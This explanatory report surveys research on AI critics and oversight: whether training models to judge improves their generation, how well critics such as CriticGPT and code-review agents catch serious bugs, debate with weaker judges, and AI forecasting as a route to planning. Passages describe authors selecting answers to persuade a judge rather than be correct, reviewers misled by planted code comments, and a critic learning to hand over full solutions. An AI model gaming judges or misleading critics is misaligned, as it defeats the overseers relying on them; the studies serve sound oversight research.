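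Training a model to imitate critiques doesn't always work. In the image experiment, some copies of the model were trained to imitate judgements and explanations written by a GPT model. The copy trained on the same 40,000 comparisons as the main critic improved its judging by less than a point, and its score on general questions about images fell from 58.6 to 56.0. Reinforcement learning, in which the model had to work out its own reasons, produced the larger gains in that experiment.

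The work most like carrying out a plan comes from Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*. They trained AI agents to handle airline bookings and retail orders, and to find products in a simulated online shop. A reviewing model went through every step an agent had taken. For each mistake, it wrote a critique and a corrected step. One copy of the agent then learned to reproduce only the corrections and another only the critiques. (Both also imitated the steps that the agent had got right, with a tenth of the weight.)

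The copies trained on critiques completed more tasks than those trained on corrections in all eight pairings of model and task, by an average of 5 percentage points. Nearly half of that average comes from a single pairing, in which the untrained agent succeeded 24.3% of the time, the one trained on corrections 37.1% and the one trained on critiques 54.8%. None of the agents had to criticise anything during the test, so learning to explain mistakes had made them better at doing the tasks.

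In two of the pairings, the reviewer was the same model as the agent. Critiques still raised the agent's success rate from 65.1% to 69.4% in customer service and from 53.1% to 60.4% in the shop, so the reviewer doesn't have to be a stronger model. It does seem to need better information, such as the reference solutions and grading criteria that the reviewer could see and the agent couldn't. In a test with the three smaller agents, withholding this information from the reviewer lowered the agents' success rates by 7.5 points on average. The reviewer of a flood plan would lack some of this information, because nobody has a reference solution for one.

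### Why the results differ

Razin and colleagues proved that a certain kind of model can exist, but their theorem doesn't show how often training would produce one. Real training adjusts weights that the model uses for many tasks, so it may improve generation even though the reward doesn't require it.

Another difference is that Pythia-1B scored each route without writing anything, whereas the models in Chen and colleagues' experiment wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Careful written reasoning helps with solving too. To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes, and asked models to continue. The model trained to judge recovered from the mistakes more often than the untrained model or the one trained to solve. This may also explain its shorter answers, since a model that can detect its own mistakes does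 fewer pointless rechecks.

Some of the apparent benefit of learning to judge, however, comes from the habit of reasoning before answering. To separate the two effects in the image experiment, Wang and colleagues trained another copy of the model, rewarding it for using the right format whatever verdict it gave. On tests of reasoning about images, the untrained model scored 42.1 when it answered directly and 43.2 when instructed to reason first. The format copy scored 43.9 and the critic 45.8. So about half of the critic's improvement over the untrained model's direct answers did not come from learning to judge. On general questions about images, the format copy did slightly worse than the untrained model while the critic did better, perhaps because comparing two descriptions with a picture had taught the critic to examine images more carefully.

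Another explanation is that, in mathematics, a model can judge an answer by solving the problem again, as Zhou's judge did. Rewarding correct verdicts then indirectly rewards solving. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes a more extreme version, which can occur when a critic is rewarded for helping another model succeed. On self-contained tasks such as mathematics, the critic can learn to solve the problem itself and give the other model a complete solution to copy.

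Solving the problem again doesn't help with checking a route, because a map can have several valid routes, and checking each step is far easier anyway. If this explanation is right, training in judging should improve generation most where solving the problem again is the easiest way to judge, and least where an easier check exists. None of these experiments varies whether an easy check is available while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation is only plausible.

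To judge a flood plan, a critic has to know how pumps, substations and rivers fail, and that knowledge would also help a planner. Writing a second plan wouldn't tell the critic whether the first is good, and there is no short list of steps to check.

The range of skills that a task teaches probably matters too. Checking routes requires little more than looking up roads, while judging programs requires following what a long chain of instructions does. In Ruan and colleagues' experiment, ordinary programming practice raised the model's score on a set of logic puzzles by 2.1 points, compared with 6.1 points when a fifth of that practice was judging programs. Training a critic across many fields might therefore improve its reasoning more generally, and it would be hard to prevent that from also improving planning.

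### An experiment that would settle the question

Yang and colleagues came closest to the right comparison. They worked only on mathematics, though, and their main results don't show how well the copies trained only to solve could judge. A better experiment would make several copies of one model and train them on the same problems:

| Copy | What earns a reward | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Nothing | Gives the starting scores |
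| Format | Reasoning first and answering in the right form | Shows how much comes from habit alone |
| Judge | Correct verdicts | Shows how much judging improves producing |
| Producer | Correct answers | Gives the gain from ordinary training |
| Frozen judge | Correct verdicts, with only an added component learning | Shows how good a judge can get while its writing stays fixed |

The judge and the producer should use equal computing power, including the power used to write the answers that the judge assesses. Both should be trained on the same answer keys, without a stronger teacher. Many of the differences found so far are only one to three points, so researchers would have to repeat each run several times to distinguish an effect from luck.

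They would then test every copy at both producing and judging. If $G$ is a copy's score for producing, the share of ordinary training's benefit that judging also delivers is

$$S=\frac{G_{\text{judge}}-G_{\text{format}}}{G_{\text{producer}}-G_{\text{format}}}.$$

A ratio near 0 means that training in judging barely changes generation, and a ratio near 1 means that it improves generation about as much as training in generation does. The image experiment gives about 0.9. The ratio is meaningless when the model trained to generate has barely improved. For Chen and colleagues' smallest model, for example, using the untrained score in place of the missing format score gives a ratio of about 7. The researchers should therefore also report the gains themselves and the corresponding ratio for how much training in generation improves judging.

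A low generation score could also be misleading. Ruan and colleagues suspect that practice at judging only suppresses the habit of writing full answers. If so, someone could easily restore that habit. Each copy should therefore get the same short course of ordinary training before a second test. If the judge then overtakes the format copy, it had gained an ability to generate that the first test did not detect.

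The tasks should include some that a model can judge by solving them again, such as contest problems, some whose answers are quick to check, such as route-finding, and some long plans in which researchers have planted flaws. The models also need to span a much wider range of sizes than they have so far. The judging copies compared in the tables above had at most 7 billion weights, and if the share in Yang and colleagues' results keeps rising with size, a reassuring result from small models wouldn't hold for the ones that companies sell.

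The plans have no answer key, so engineers would have to compare them without knowing which copy wrote each one. The developer in the opening example would want to see that the judge finds more of the planted flaws than the format copy does, and that engineers don't prefer the judge's plans.

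## Do AI critics catch the errors that matter?

Suppose a developer trains a good critic of flood plans without improving the planner. The critic protects the city only if it finds the faults that would let water in and the council can tell those faults from everything else the critic lists. Most experiments count the flaws a critic finds. Fewer measure how serious those flaws are or whether the critique improves the reader's judgement.

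The source of the mistakes also matters. Some experiments use mistakes that people or models made naturally, while others plant them so that researchers know exactly what a critic should find. Few experiments include an author who is trying to get a mistake past the critic, although that case worries safety researchers most.

### Summaries and short programs

In the 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, paid reviewers listed as many flaws as they could find in a summary, reading only as much of the original text as they needed. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The assisted reviewers found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. When a model had written the summaries, unassisted reviewers found flaws in 54% of them and assisted reviewers in 78%. The biggest increase was in minor flaws, but assisted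 reviewers also found more major and critical ones.

People might have listed more flaws with AI help only because they accepted bad objections. Saunders and colleagues therefore had some people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and record it. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The people who planted the flaws judged 73% of the critiques from unassisted reviewers valid and 71% of those from assisted reviewers, so the extra critiques were about as good as the rest. Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws, in a task that takes people about ten minutes at most.

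Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that looks for bugs in short programs (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to rate critiques of the altered code. They then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write the kind of critique the programmers rated highly.

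CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed around 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT. On code with bugs that ChatGPT had introduced itself, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

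Both models also reported trivial problems and nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. CriticGPT did this less often than ChatGPT, and a person working with CriticGPT did it even less often. The person and the model together caught about as many bugs as the model alone, so in this experiment people improved the model's critiques mainly by deleting bad comments. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in newer systems, where useful comments can be hard to find among the rest when developers design the system to find every issue.

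McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to programming. A second reviewer read CriticGPT's critiques and found a serious problem in 24% of the answers it had flagged. When second reviewers checked answers rated flawless without a critique, they found serious problems in only 6%. Part of the difference comes from which answers CriticGPT flagged, and part from what its critiques pointed out.

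### Noticing a flaw and naming it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared three ways of choosing between two answers by the same model:

- **Generation:** take either answer at random.
- **Discrimination:** keep the answer that gets the better yes-or-no score from the model.
- **Critique:** have the model criticise both answers, have a person judge how serious each valid criticism is, and keep the answer with the less serious one.

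People then compare the chosen answer with one drawn at random from the same pair. A random choice wins half the time. A perfect choice scores

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 1=\tfrac34,$$

because half the time both are the same answer, which counts as half a win, and half the time the better answer beats the worse one.

The models chose better summaries by scoring them directly (discrimination) than by critiquing them, and the gap stayed about the same as models got larger. Saunders and colleagues took this to mean that the models left relevant knowledge out of their critiques. If so, a critic could correctly score the flood plan as poor but mention only a misspelt street name in its written critique, and the council wouldn't learn what made the plan poor.

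Part of the gap may have a less troubling explanation. A model might recognise the writing style of someone whose summaries tend to be bad, and mark the summary down without finding any flaw in it. The gap also varied by task, appearing on a type of logic puzzle but reversing on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested the same two abilities on harder material, using models from 2024 and 2025. They collected worked solutions in several fields, with experts' notes on the errors in the flawed ones. Each model had to say whether a solution was correct and, if not, name the error. Another model then judged whether that error matched the one the expert had noted.

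| Material | Flawed items where the best model named the right error | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80% | 34% for one clinician |
| Graduate-level science | 69% | 79% for a model that could also see the correct solution |
| University mathematics | 87% | 91% for a model that could also see the correct solution |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 77% | 60% for human experts |
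| Such arguments when they reach the right verdict for the wrong reason | 40% | 26% for human experts |

GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at saying whether a science solution was flawed, but clearly worse at naming the error. A test that scored only the verdicts would not have shown this difference.

Naming the right error matters because people act on the reason as well as the verdict. Suppose a critic rejects the flood plan over a misread tide table when the real fault is the substation. The verdict is correct, but the planner corrects the tide figures and leaves the substation as it was. The last row of the results table suggests that this kind of mistake is hard to notice. When an argument had a sound conclusion but bad reasoning, both models and experts usually failed to say what was wrong with it. Recchia and colleagues point out that the experts' low scores may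 also mean that they describe the same error in different ways.

### Frontier models as reviewers of real code

Software now offers much better evidence about serious work, because programmers record bugs and who fixed them. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to public programs, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. AI agents reviewed the changes without being told that they contained bugs. An agent succeeded if one of its top five comments identified the bug.

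The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Opus 4.6 had found 47.7% five months earlier. Opus 5 did better on bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged (79.6%) than on bugs found only afterwards (64.2%). The lower score is arguably more impressive, since the original review had missed those bugs.

The agents found severe bugs more easily than mild ones. They did worse on large changes and on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the program. Yang and colleagues also ran the test on 800 changes to one company's private code, and detection fell by as much as 25.5%. More of the bugs in that code depended on knowledge about the project that the change itself didn't show. False alarms didn't lower the scores, so an agent could succeed with one good comment and four bad ones.

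*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, and the models did much worse. It lists the 2,457 bugs present in 20 programs on 1 January 2025 that the maintainers (the people responsible for each program) fixed over the next 18 months. Ten recent models then searched copies of the programs from that date for bugs.

The agents found less than 1% of the listed bugs when asked to audit a whole program at once. Paina and colleagues then split each program into small groups of files and gave each group to a separate session. The best run found 20.8% of the bugs, but only 6.7% of the 8,285 problems it reported matched something the maintainers had fixed.

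Most of the rest were real bugs too. A panel of models, which largely agreed with a human grader, judged about 85% of a sample of the agents' findings to be valid. Maintainers mostly hadn't got round to fixing them, and Paina and colleagues estimate that at the current pace more than two thirds of the valid ones would stay unfixed for at least a decade. The agents tended to report local slips such as wrong arithmetic, whereas maintainers more often fixed programs that failed to handle some kind of input they should accept.

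Maintainers' fixes are a reasonable guide to which bugs matter, but they favour faults that users have already run into. A serious fault that appears only in rare conditions can go unfixed for years, and some of the agents' ignored findings may be of that kind. Someone would still have to sort through them. At ten minutes each, checking 8,285 reports would take one person about 35 working weeks, or 2.7 hours for every listed bug found.

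The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Yang and colleagues gave the agent changes with a median length of 189 lines, whereas the programs that Paina and colleagues used averaged 57,000 lines. Knowing roughly where to look seems to help a great deal. A critic of a flood plan may not know where to look, because the fault could be in any paragraph or in something the plan leaves out.

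These scores also depend on the standard used to judge the models. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested eight models on 100 code changes, and none detected more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Yang and colleagues argue against using human comments as the standard, because those comments include quibbles and miss valid points. Yang's team instead counted only bugs that somebody later fixed.

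These scores don't measure whether people make better decisions with an AI reviewer. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which experienced developers read AI-written reviews. The reviews drew their attention to particular places, and they found additional minor issues but no additional serious ones. They also didn't save time or feel more confident. Opus 5's higher detection rate might change that result, but finding out would require another experiment with people.

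### A critic that knows more than the judge

The experiments suggest that a critic helps a judge who knows less than the author only if the critic knows something the judge doesn't, the judge can confirm the critic's objection with little effort, and nobody has trained the author to defeat the critic.

Work on debate suggests that the critic's knowledge matters. In debate, one AI system proposes an answer, another criticises it, and a judge decides whether to accept it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this method with a weaker model as the judge, standing in for a person who supervises systems more capable than she is. The proposer and the critic were copies of a stronger model, and the tasks were programming-contest problems and visual logic puzzles. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its answer and no critic replied.

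They scored the judge by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for simply agreeing with everything. For each type of verdict ("right" or "wrong"), let $P$ be the share of those verdicts that are accurate, and $R$ the share of answers of that type that the judge identifies. Then

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro-F1 is the average of the two values. If 70% of answers are right, a judge who accepts everything is accurate 70% of the time. Its $F_1$ is 0.82 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

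| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from adding the critic (points of macro-F1) | How often the judge did its own checking, without → with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

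(The last column covers only cases in which the judge reached the correct verdict.)

In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at judging answers than at producing them, so that gap doesn't explain why the critic helped in only three. The critic helped in the pairings where it was a better judge of the answers than the judge was alone. There, adding the critic made the judge accept fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and hardly changed how many right ones it rejected. Earlier debate experiments fit this pattern. Elasky and colleagues recount that debate helped more when only the debaters could read a story than when the judge could read it too.

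Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Without the later rebuttals, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A city might therefore get most of the benefit of debate by asking for one independent critique.

There were only five pairings, and the Qwen gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the judge had simpler instructions. In both failures, the critic was no better than the judge and the judge did less checking, so the scores alone can't show which of these caused the failures.

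### Objections that a judge can confirm

Individual cases help separate the two explanations. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes one success and one failure. In the successful case, the task was to connect $n$ points in a tree, a network that branches downward from a single root, so that the sizes of all the subtrees added up to a given number $s$. A point's subtree consists of the point and everything below it. The proposer's program declared the task impossible only if $s$ was smaller than $n$. The judge, working alone, tried the sample inputs and accepted the program.

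The critic objected that the smallest possible sum is larger than $n$. If every other point hangs directly from the root, the root's subtree has size $n$ and each of the others has size 1, so the sum is

$$n+(n-1)=2n-1.$$

With three points, the smallest sum is 5, but the program would have attempted a sum of 3. The judge worked through this example and rejected the program. The critic had reduced the question to a short calculation, so the judge didn't have to solve the whole problem.

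In the failure, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong result when $n=0$. The judge wrote out a table of checks, which stated that the program handled zero as a special case, but the program contained no such case. The judge missed an error that the critic had caught, and could have confirmed it with a brief look at the code. Even an easy check doesn't help if the judge only decides whether to believe the critic instead of checking the claim.

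Some critiques will be too hard for the judge to confirm. One proposal is to have somebody criticise the critique, on the theory that each further step is easier than the last. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions on reading, mathematics and reasoning. Some participants answered directly, some first read two other people's answers, and some also read two critiques of those answers.

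The participants who read the critiques scored 16 percentage points higher on average than those who answered directly. But each of their verdicts also took more work, since it drew on two answers and two critiques. When Wen and colleagues compared them with a vote among direct answers that took about the same total effort, the lead fell to 4.5 points on average. Compared with a vote among first-level critics that took similar effort, the lead was 1.6 points, or about one question in 64. The extra level of criticism seems to help people a little, at least on questions like these.

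When an AI system wrote the answers and critiques, people gained mostly from reading the answers. On hard mathematics questions, people scored 44% alone and 69% after reading two answers by a model that scored 63%. They scored 70% after also reading the model's critiques, and 66% after adding its critiques of those critiques. Wen and colleagues left out questions that the model always got wrong, which are the ones where overseers most need to disagree with it.

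The models tested mostly gained little from criticising their own critiques. One model with 14 billion weights found the right answer 55.5% of the time when it was among the two answers given, but 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. The model was almost entirely choosing between the answers it was given. If a city asked such a critic to compare two plans with the same hidden fault, the critic would probably recommend one of them with confidence.

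### Authors who adapt to the critic

A little adversarial effort can make bugs harder to find. McAleese and colleagues asked programmers to plant bugs and confirm that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They didn't enforce the rule strictly, but the bugs became noticeably harder to spot, both for AI critics and for the researchers. Yang and colleagues found cases in which reviewing agents were misled by the description of a change or by a comment in the code. Presumably nobody had written those to fool an AI reviewer, but someone who wanted to get a bug through could easily do so.

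Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested what happens when the author's answers come under pressure to win. They asked whether answers become more convincing faster than they become more accurate. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 answers and 50 critiques of each answer. A weaker model then gave its probability $J(a,c)$ that answer $a$ was right after reading critique $c$. In the ideal version of this game, the author looks for the answer that best survives the worst critique:

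$$\max_a\,\min_c\,J(a,c).$$

The researchers approximated this with best-of-n, which let them vary the pressure without generating anything new. If the judge's scores rank $N$ answers from worst (1) to best ($N$), best-of-n picks the answer with rank $r$ with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 answers, the top one has a 2% chance when $n=1$ and a 33% chance when $n=20$.

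On the programming questions, selecting against the judge alone made the answers more convincing but less accurate, as researchers have also found with reward models. Adding a critic removed that effect. On the visual puzzles, selecting against the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a rebuttal by the author raised accuracy further in programming and puzzles but lowered it in formal proof. So even with only 20 attempts, selection can make answers more convincing but less accurate. This doesn't always happen, and an ordinary critic can sometimes prevent it.

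Arcadia also tried selecting the critiques that most lowered the judge's opinion of an answer. This made no clear difference to the accuracy of the chosen answers. But the experiment was too noisy to detect a small benefit, and to save money, the researchers didn't let the critics reason privately before writing. As a result, a critic would often announce several flaws, retract them, and only then find a real one, by which time the judge had good reason to distrust it. A critic could lose the council's trust in the same way if it raised forty weak objections before mentioning the substation.

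Choosing the best of 20 answers also applies much less optimization pressure than training does. Reinforcement learning could teach an author a trick that works on the judge across many questions. Arcadia's method can't detect such a trick because it handles each question separately.

### How far the experiments are from a flood plan

The case that matters is a critic reading a long plan whose failure would hurt people, and some of the studies resemble it much more closely than others.

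| Study | Where the errors came from | What the critic read | Distance from a consequential plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Natural mistakes, and flaws that people planted to mislead | A summary of a short text | Far, since a person can check one in minutes |
| McAleese and colleagues | Natural bugs, and bugs that people planted to get past a critic | A short program | Far, since reviewers can run the code |
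| Recchia and colleagues | Natural mistakes by models, and planted ones | Worked solutions and arguments | Far, since experts already know the answers |
| Wen and colleagues | Natural mistakes by people and models | Answers to multiple-choice questions | Very far |
| Elasky and colleagues | Natural mistakes by an untrained author | A contest program or puzzle solution | Far in subject, closer in having a judge weaker than the author |
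| Arcadia Alignment | Natural mistakes, in answers selected to win over the judge | A program, formal proof or puzzle solution | Far in subject, closer in putting the author under pressure |
| Yang and colleagues | Natural bugs | A change to a real program | Nearer, since the work is real |
| Paina and colleagues | Natural bugs | A whole program | Nearest in length, though only bugs that came to light count |

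Every study in the table needed an answer key, a planted flaw, an expert's opinion or a later repair to establish what the errors were. That requirement leaves out many of the objections a good critic of plans would raise. Suppose the critic objects that a higher wall will encourage people to build behind it, so that a flood in 30 years would do more damage than one today. The council needs a forecast to decide whether the objection is right, because it can't check this on a map, as it could the site of the substation, or work it out from a small example.

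## Does better forecasting lead to better planning?

Much of what people can say for or against a long-range plan is a forecast, including the objection that a higher wall will encourage people to build behind it. Forecasting is also the kind of checking with the clearest ground truth, because the event eventually happens or doesn't. If developers can advance any kind of checking ahead of generation and measure the result, they should be able to do it with forecasting. But an AI that forecasts well may need very little extra software to plan.

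### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the river will top the wall this winter:

- if it does, she scores $(0.8-1)^2=0.04$;
- if it doesn't, she scores $(0.8-0)^2=0.64$.

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. If the true chance of the event is $q$, the average score is

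$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

so she can't do better than to report the true chance. The second term is luck, which no forecaster can remove, and it is largest for events that are close to a toss-up. Scores are therefore hard to interpret unless the forecasters answered the same questions.

A language model will look like a better forecaster than it is if it has already seen the news it is supposed to predict. The safest test uses events that haven't happened yet. FutureEval, a benchmark that Metaculus (2026) launched in February, works this way. Past-casting, in which a bot forecasts past events using only older data, gives faster feedback but risks leaking the outcomes. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out that past-casting also lets developers change a bot's instructions and rerun the same questions, which wouldn't work with a person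 who remembers the answers.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecaster is usually a general model such as Claude or ChatGPT inside a scaffold, a program that takes the model through a long research process. For example, the startup Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models.

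The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In an earlier update, the Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about unusual events. The Institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

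Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The Institute adjusts for this statistically, but concedes that the adjustment gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026) objects that forecasters are given the market's current price with each market question. By August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than that price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't beat it either. A system could therefore score well by copying the price.

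Metaculus reports that professional forecasters still beat the bots in its bot tournament from January to April 2026. Then, on 5 September, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, though. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches, but still judges AI to be close to human performance.

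The winner, Jeffrey Liang, built his bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. So most of the skill may come from the general models, which AI companies are improving anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts those models only about six months behind the specialised systems. If that is right, building a specialised forecaster gives a lead of roughly six months over using a general model.

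### Three flood policies, then five thousand

Suppose a flood would do $500 million of damage, and the city asks an AI forecaster how likely one is within 25 years under each of three policies. The expected cost of each policy is its construction cost plus $500 million times the chance of a flood under that policy.

| Policy | Cost to build | Forecast chance of a flood | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
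| Raise the wall | $40 million | 20% | $140 million |
| Raise the wall and add pumps | $70 million | 8% | $110 million |
| Build a harbour gate | $120 million | 3% | $135 million |

The forecaster has proposed nothing, but the council can now choose the wall with pumps. All it had to supply was a list of options and a rule for choosing:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\,\bigl[c(a)+\hat p(a)\,L\bigr],$$

where $c(a)$ is the cost of action $a$, $\hat p(a)$ the forecast chance of a flood if the city takes it, and $L$ the damage.

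A simple program can write the list of plans without any model of flooding. Combining 20 wall heights, 10 pump sizes, 5 gate designs and 5 schedules for moving homes gives 5,000 plans. A superforecaster's prediction can cost over $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, whereas the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At $3 each, 5,000 forecasts would cost $15,000, while the same number from superforecasters could cost more than $50 million. A planner built around this forecaster depends as much on its low price as on its accuracy.

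*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula we can use to estimate how much the search gains. Suppose the forecast quality and true quality of the plans are normally distributed with correlation $r$. A plan whose forecast is $z$ standard deviations above the mean then has an expected true quality only $rz$ standard deviations above the mean. Among many plans, the highest forecast is about as many standard deviations above the mean as the highest true quality, so the plan with the highest forecast has, on average, about a fraction $r$ of the best plan's advantage over the average plan.

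With $r=0.7$, choosing the plan with the best forecast from three gives one that is about 0.6 standard deviations better than average. Choosing from 5,000 gives one that is about 2.6 better. If a better forecaster raises $r$ to 0.9, the figure for 5,000 plans rises to 3.3, even though the program that writes the plans hasn't changed. This is the selection route from the objection that better checkers make better generators.

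The formula assumes that errors are random. If the forecaster always overlooks electrical substations, a search through 5,000 plans will tend to favour those that save money by leaving substations unprotected, and the city may not find out for decades.

### Events, conditions and causes

Most tournament questions are about events that the forecaster can't influence. Such forecasts can still guide action when the payoff depends only on whether the event happens. On the prediction market Kalshi, for example, a bot that gives an event a 60% chance should buy a contract that costs 45 cents and pays $1 if the event happens. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck may have played a large part.

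Flood planning requires conditional forecasts, because the council's choice changes the outcome. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. Experts there expect gradual improvement and think AI is still worse at conditional forecasting than top superforecasters.

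Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose stormy and calm decades are equally likely, and the council tends to build the gate when it expects storms:

| | Stormy decade | Calm decade |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the council builds the gate | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a flood with the gate | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of a flood without it | 20% | 4% |

The gate halves the risk in either kind of decade. But if we learn only that the council built it, the decade is probably stormy, and the chance of a flood is $0.8\times10\%+0.2\times2\%=8.4\%$, compared with $0.2\times20\%+0.8\times4\%=7.2\%$ if we learn that the council didn't build it. Both forecasts are correct and would get good Brier scores, yet a planner that relied on them would reject the gate. The council needs to know that building the gate would *cause* the average risk to fall from 12% to 6%.

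One remedy is to forecast separately for every combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but manageable for an AI. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The Institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

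So an AI system could win forecasting tournaments and still be poor at predicting the effects of actions. That may reassure people who worry that forecasters will become planners, but the council needs this skill to judge whether a higher wall would make future floods worse.

### Predicting the results of AI experiments

Forecasts about actions get quick feedback in AI research. A researcher proposes a change to how a model learns, a forecaster estimates how much it will help, and a training run then measures the effect.

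In 2025, ordinary models could barely predict which of two research ideas would work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested them on pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards. To keep the results from leaking to the model, the researchers required at least one idea in each test pair to be newer than its training data, and let it look up only older papers. GPT-4.1 was right about half the time. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, a version that could also look up papers was right 77% of the time on 1,585 new pairs.

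On 45 harder pairs, the trained system chose correctly 29 times, and a majority vote of five specialists did so 22 times. On 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, the system was right 21 times. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is weak evidence that the system can judge unpublished ideas.

By October 2026, general models could do a version of this without special training. Bansal and colleagues showed five of them a program, its score on a machine-learning task and a proposed change to it. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted correctly 82% of the time whether the change would help or hurt. Its forecasts explained 49% of the variation in results, equivalent to the correlation of 0.7 in the flood example. Its accuracy varied a lot between tasks, and like the other models, it underestimated large effects. Bansal and colleagues conclude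 that forecasts can help researchers decide which experiments to run first, but can't replace the experiments.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether better forecasts lead to better research. In each of eight rounds, an AI forecaster received 16 new ideas for improving the training of a small language model and chose three to run. Some versions of the forecaster had also read the records of 244 earlier experiments. Every version received the same new ideas, so any difference in results came from which ones it chose. The best improvement found was 15.8% larger on average when the records came from the same setting, and 11.6% larger when they came from four other settings.

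This is fairly direct evidence that better forecasting produces better planning, although it comes from five repetitions on one small model. The records also improved the forecasts far more than extra reasoning did. Raising the forecaster's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.61 to 0.65, while supplying records at low effort raised it to 0.89.

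Forecasters like these can also speed up safety research, since the method doesn't depend on an experiment's purpose. But Wang and colleagues warn that it could accelerate AI capabilities and concentrate advantages in companies with large archives of past experiments. They also cite a system that uses predicted results as the reward for training research agents, and Wen and colleagues propose their own predictor for the same purpose. Used this way, forecasts would improve the agents as well as the choice of experiments.

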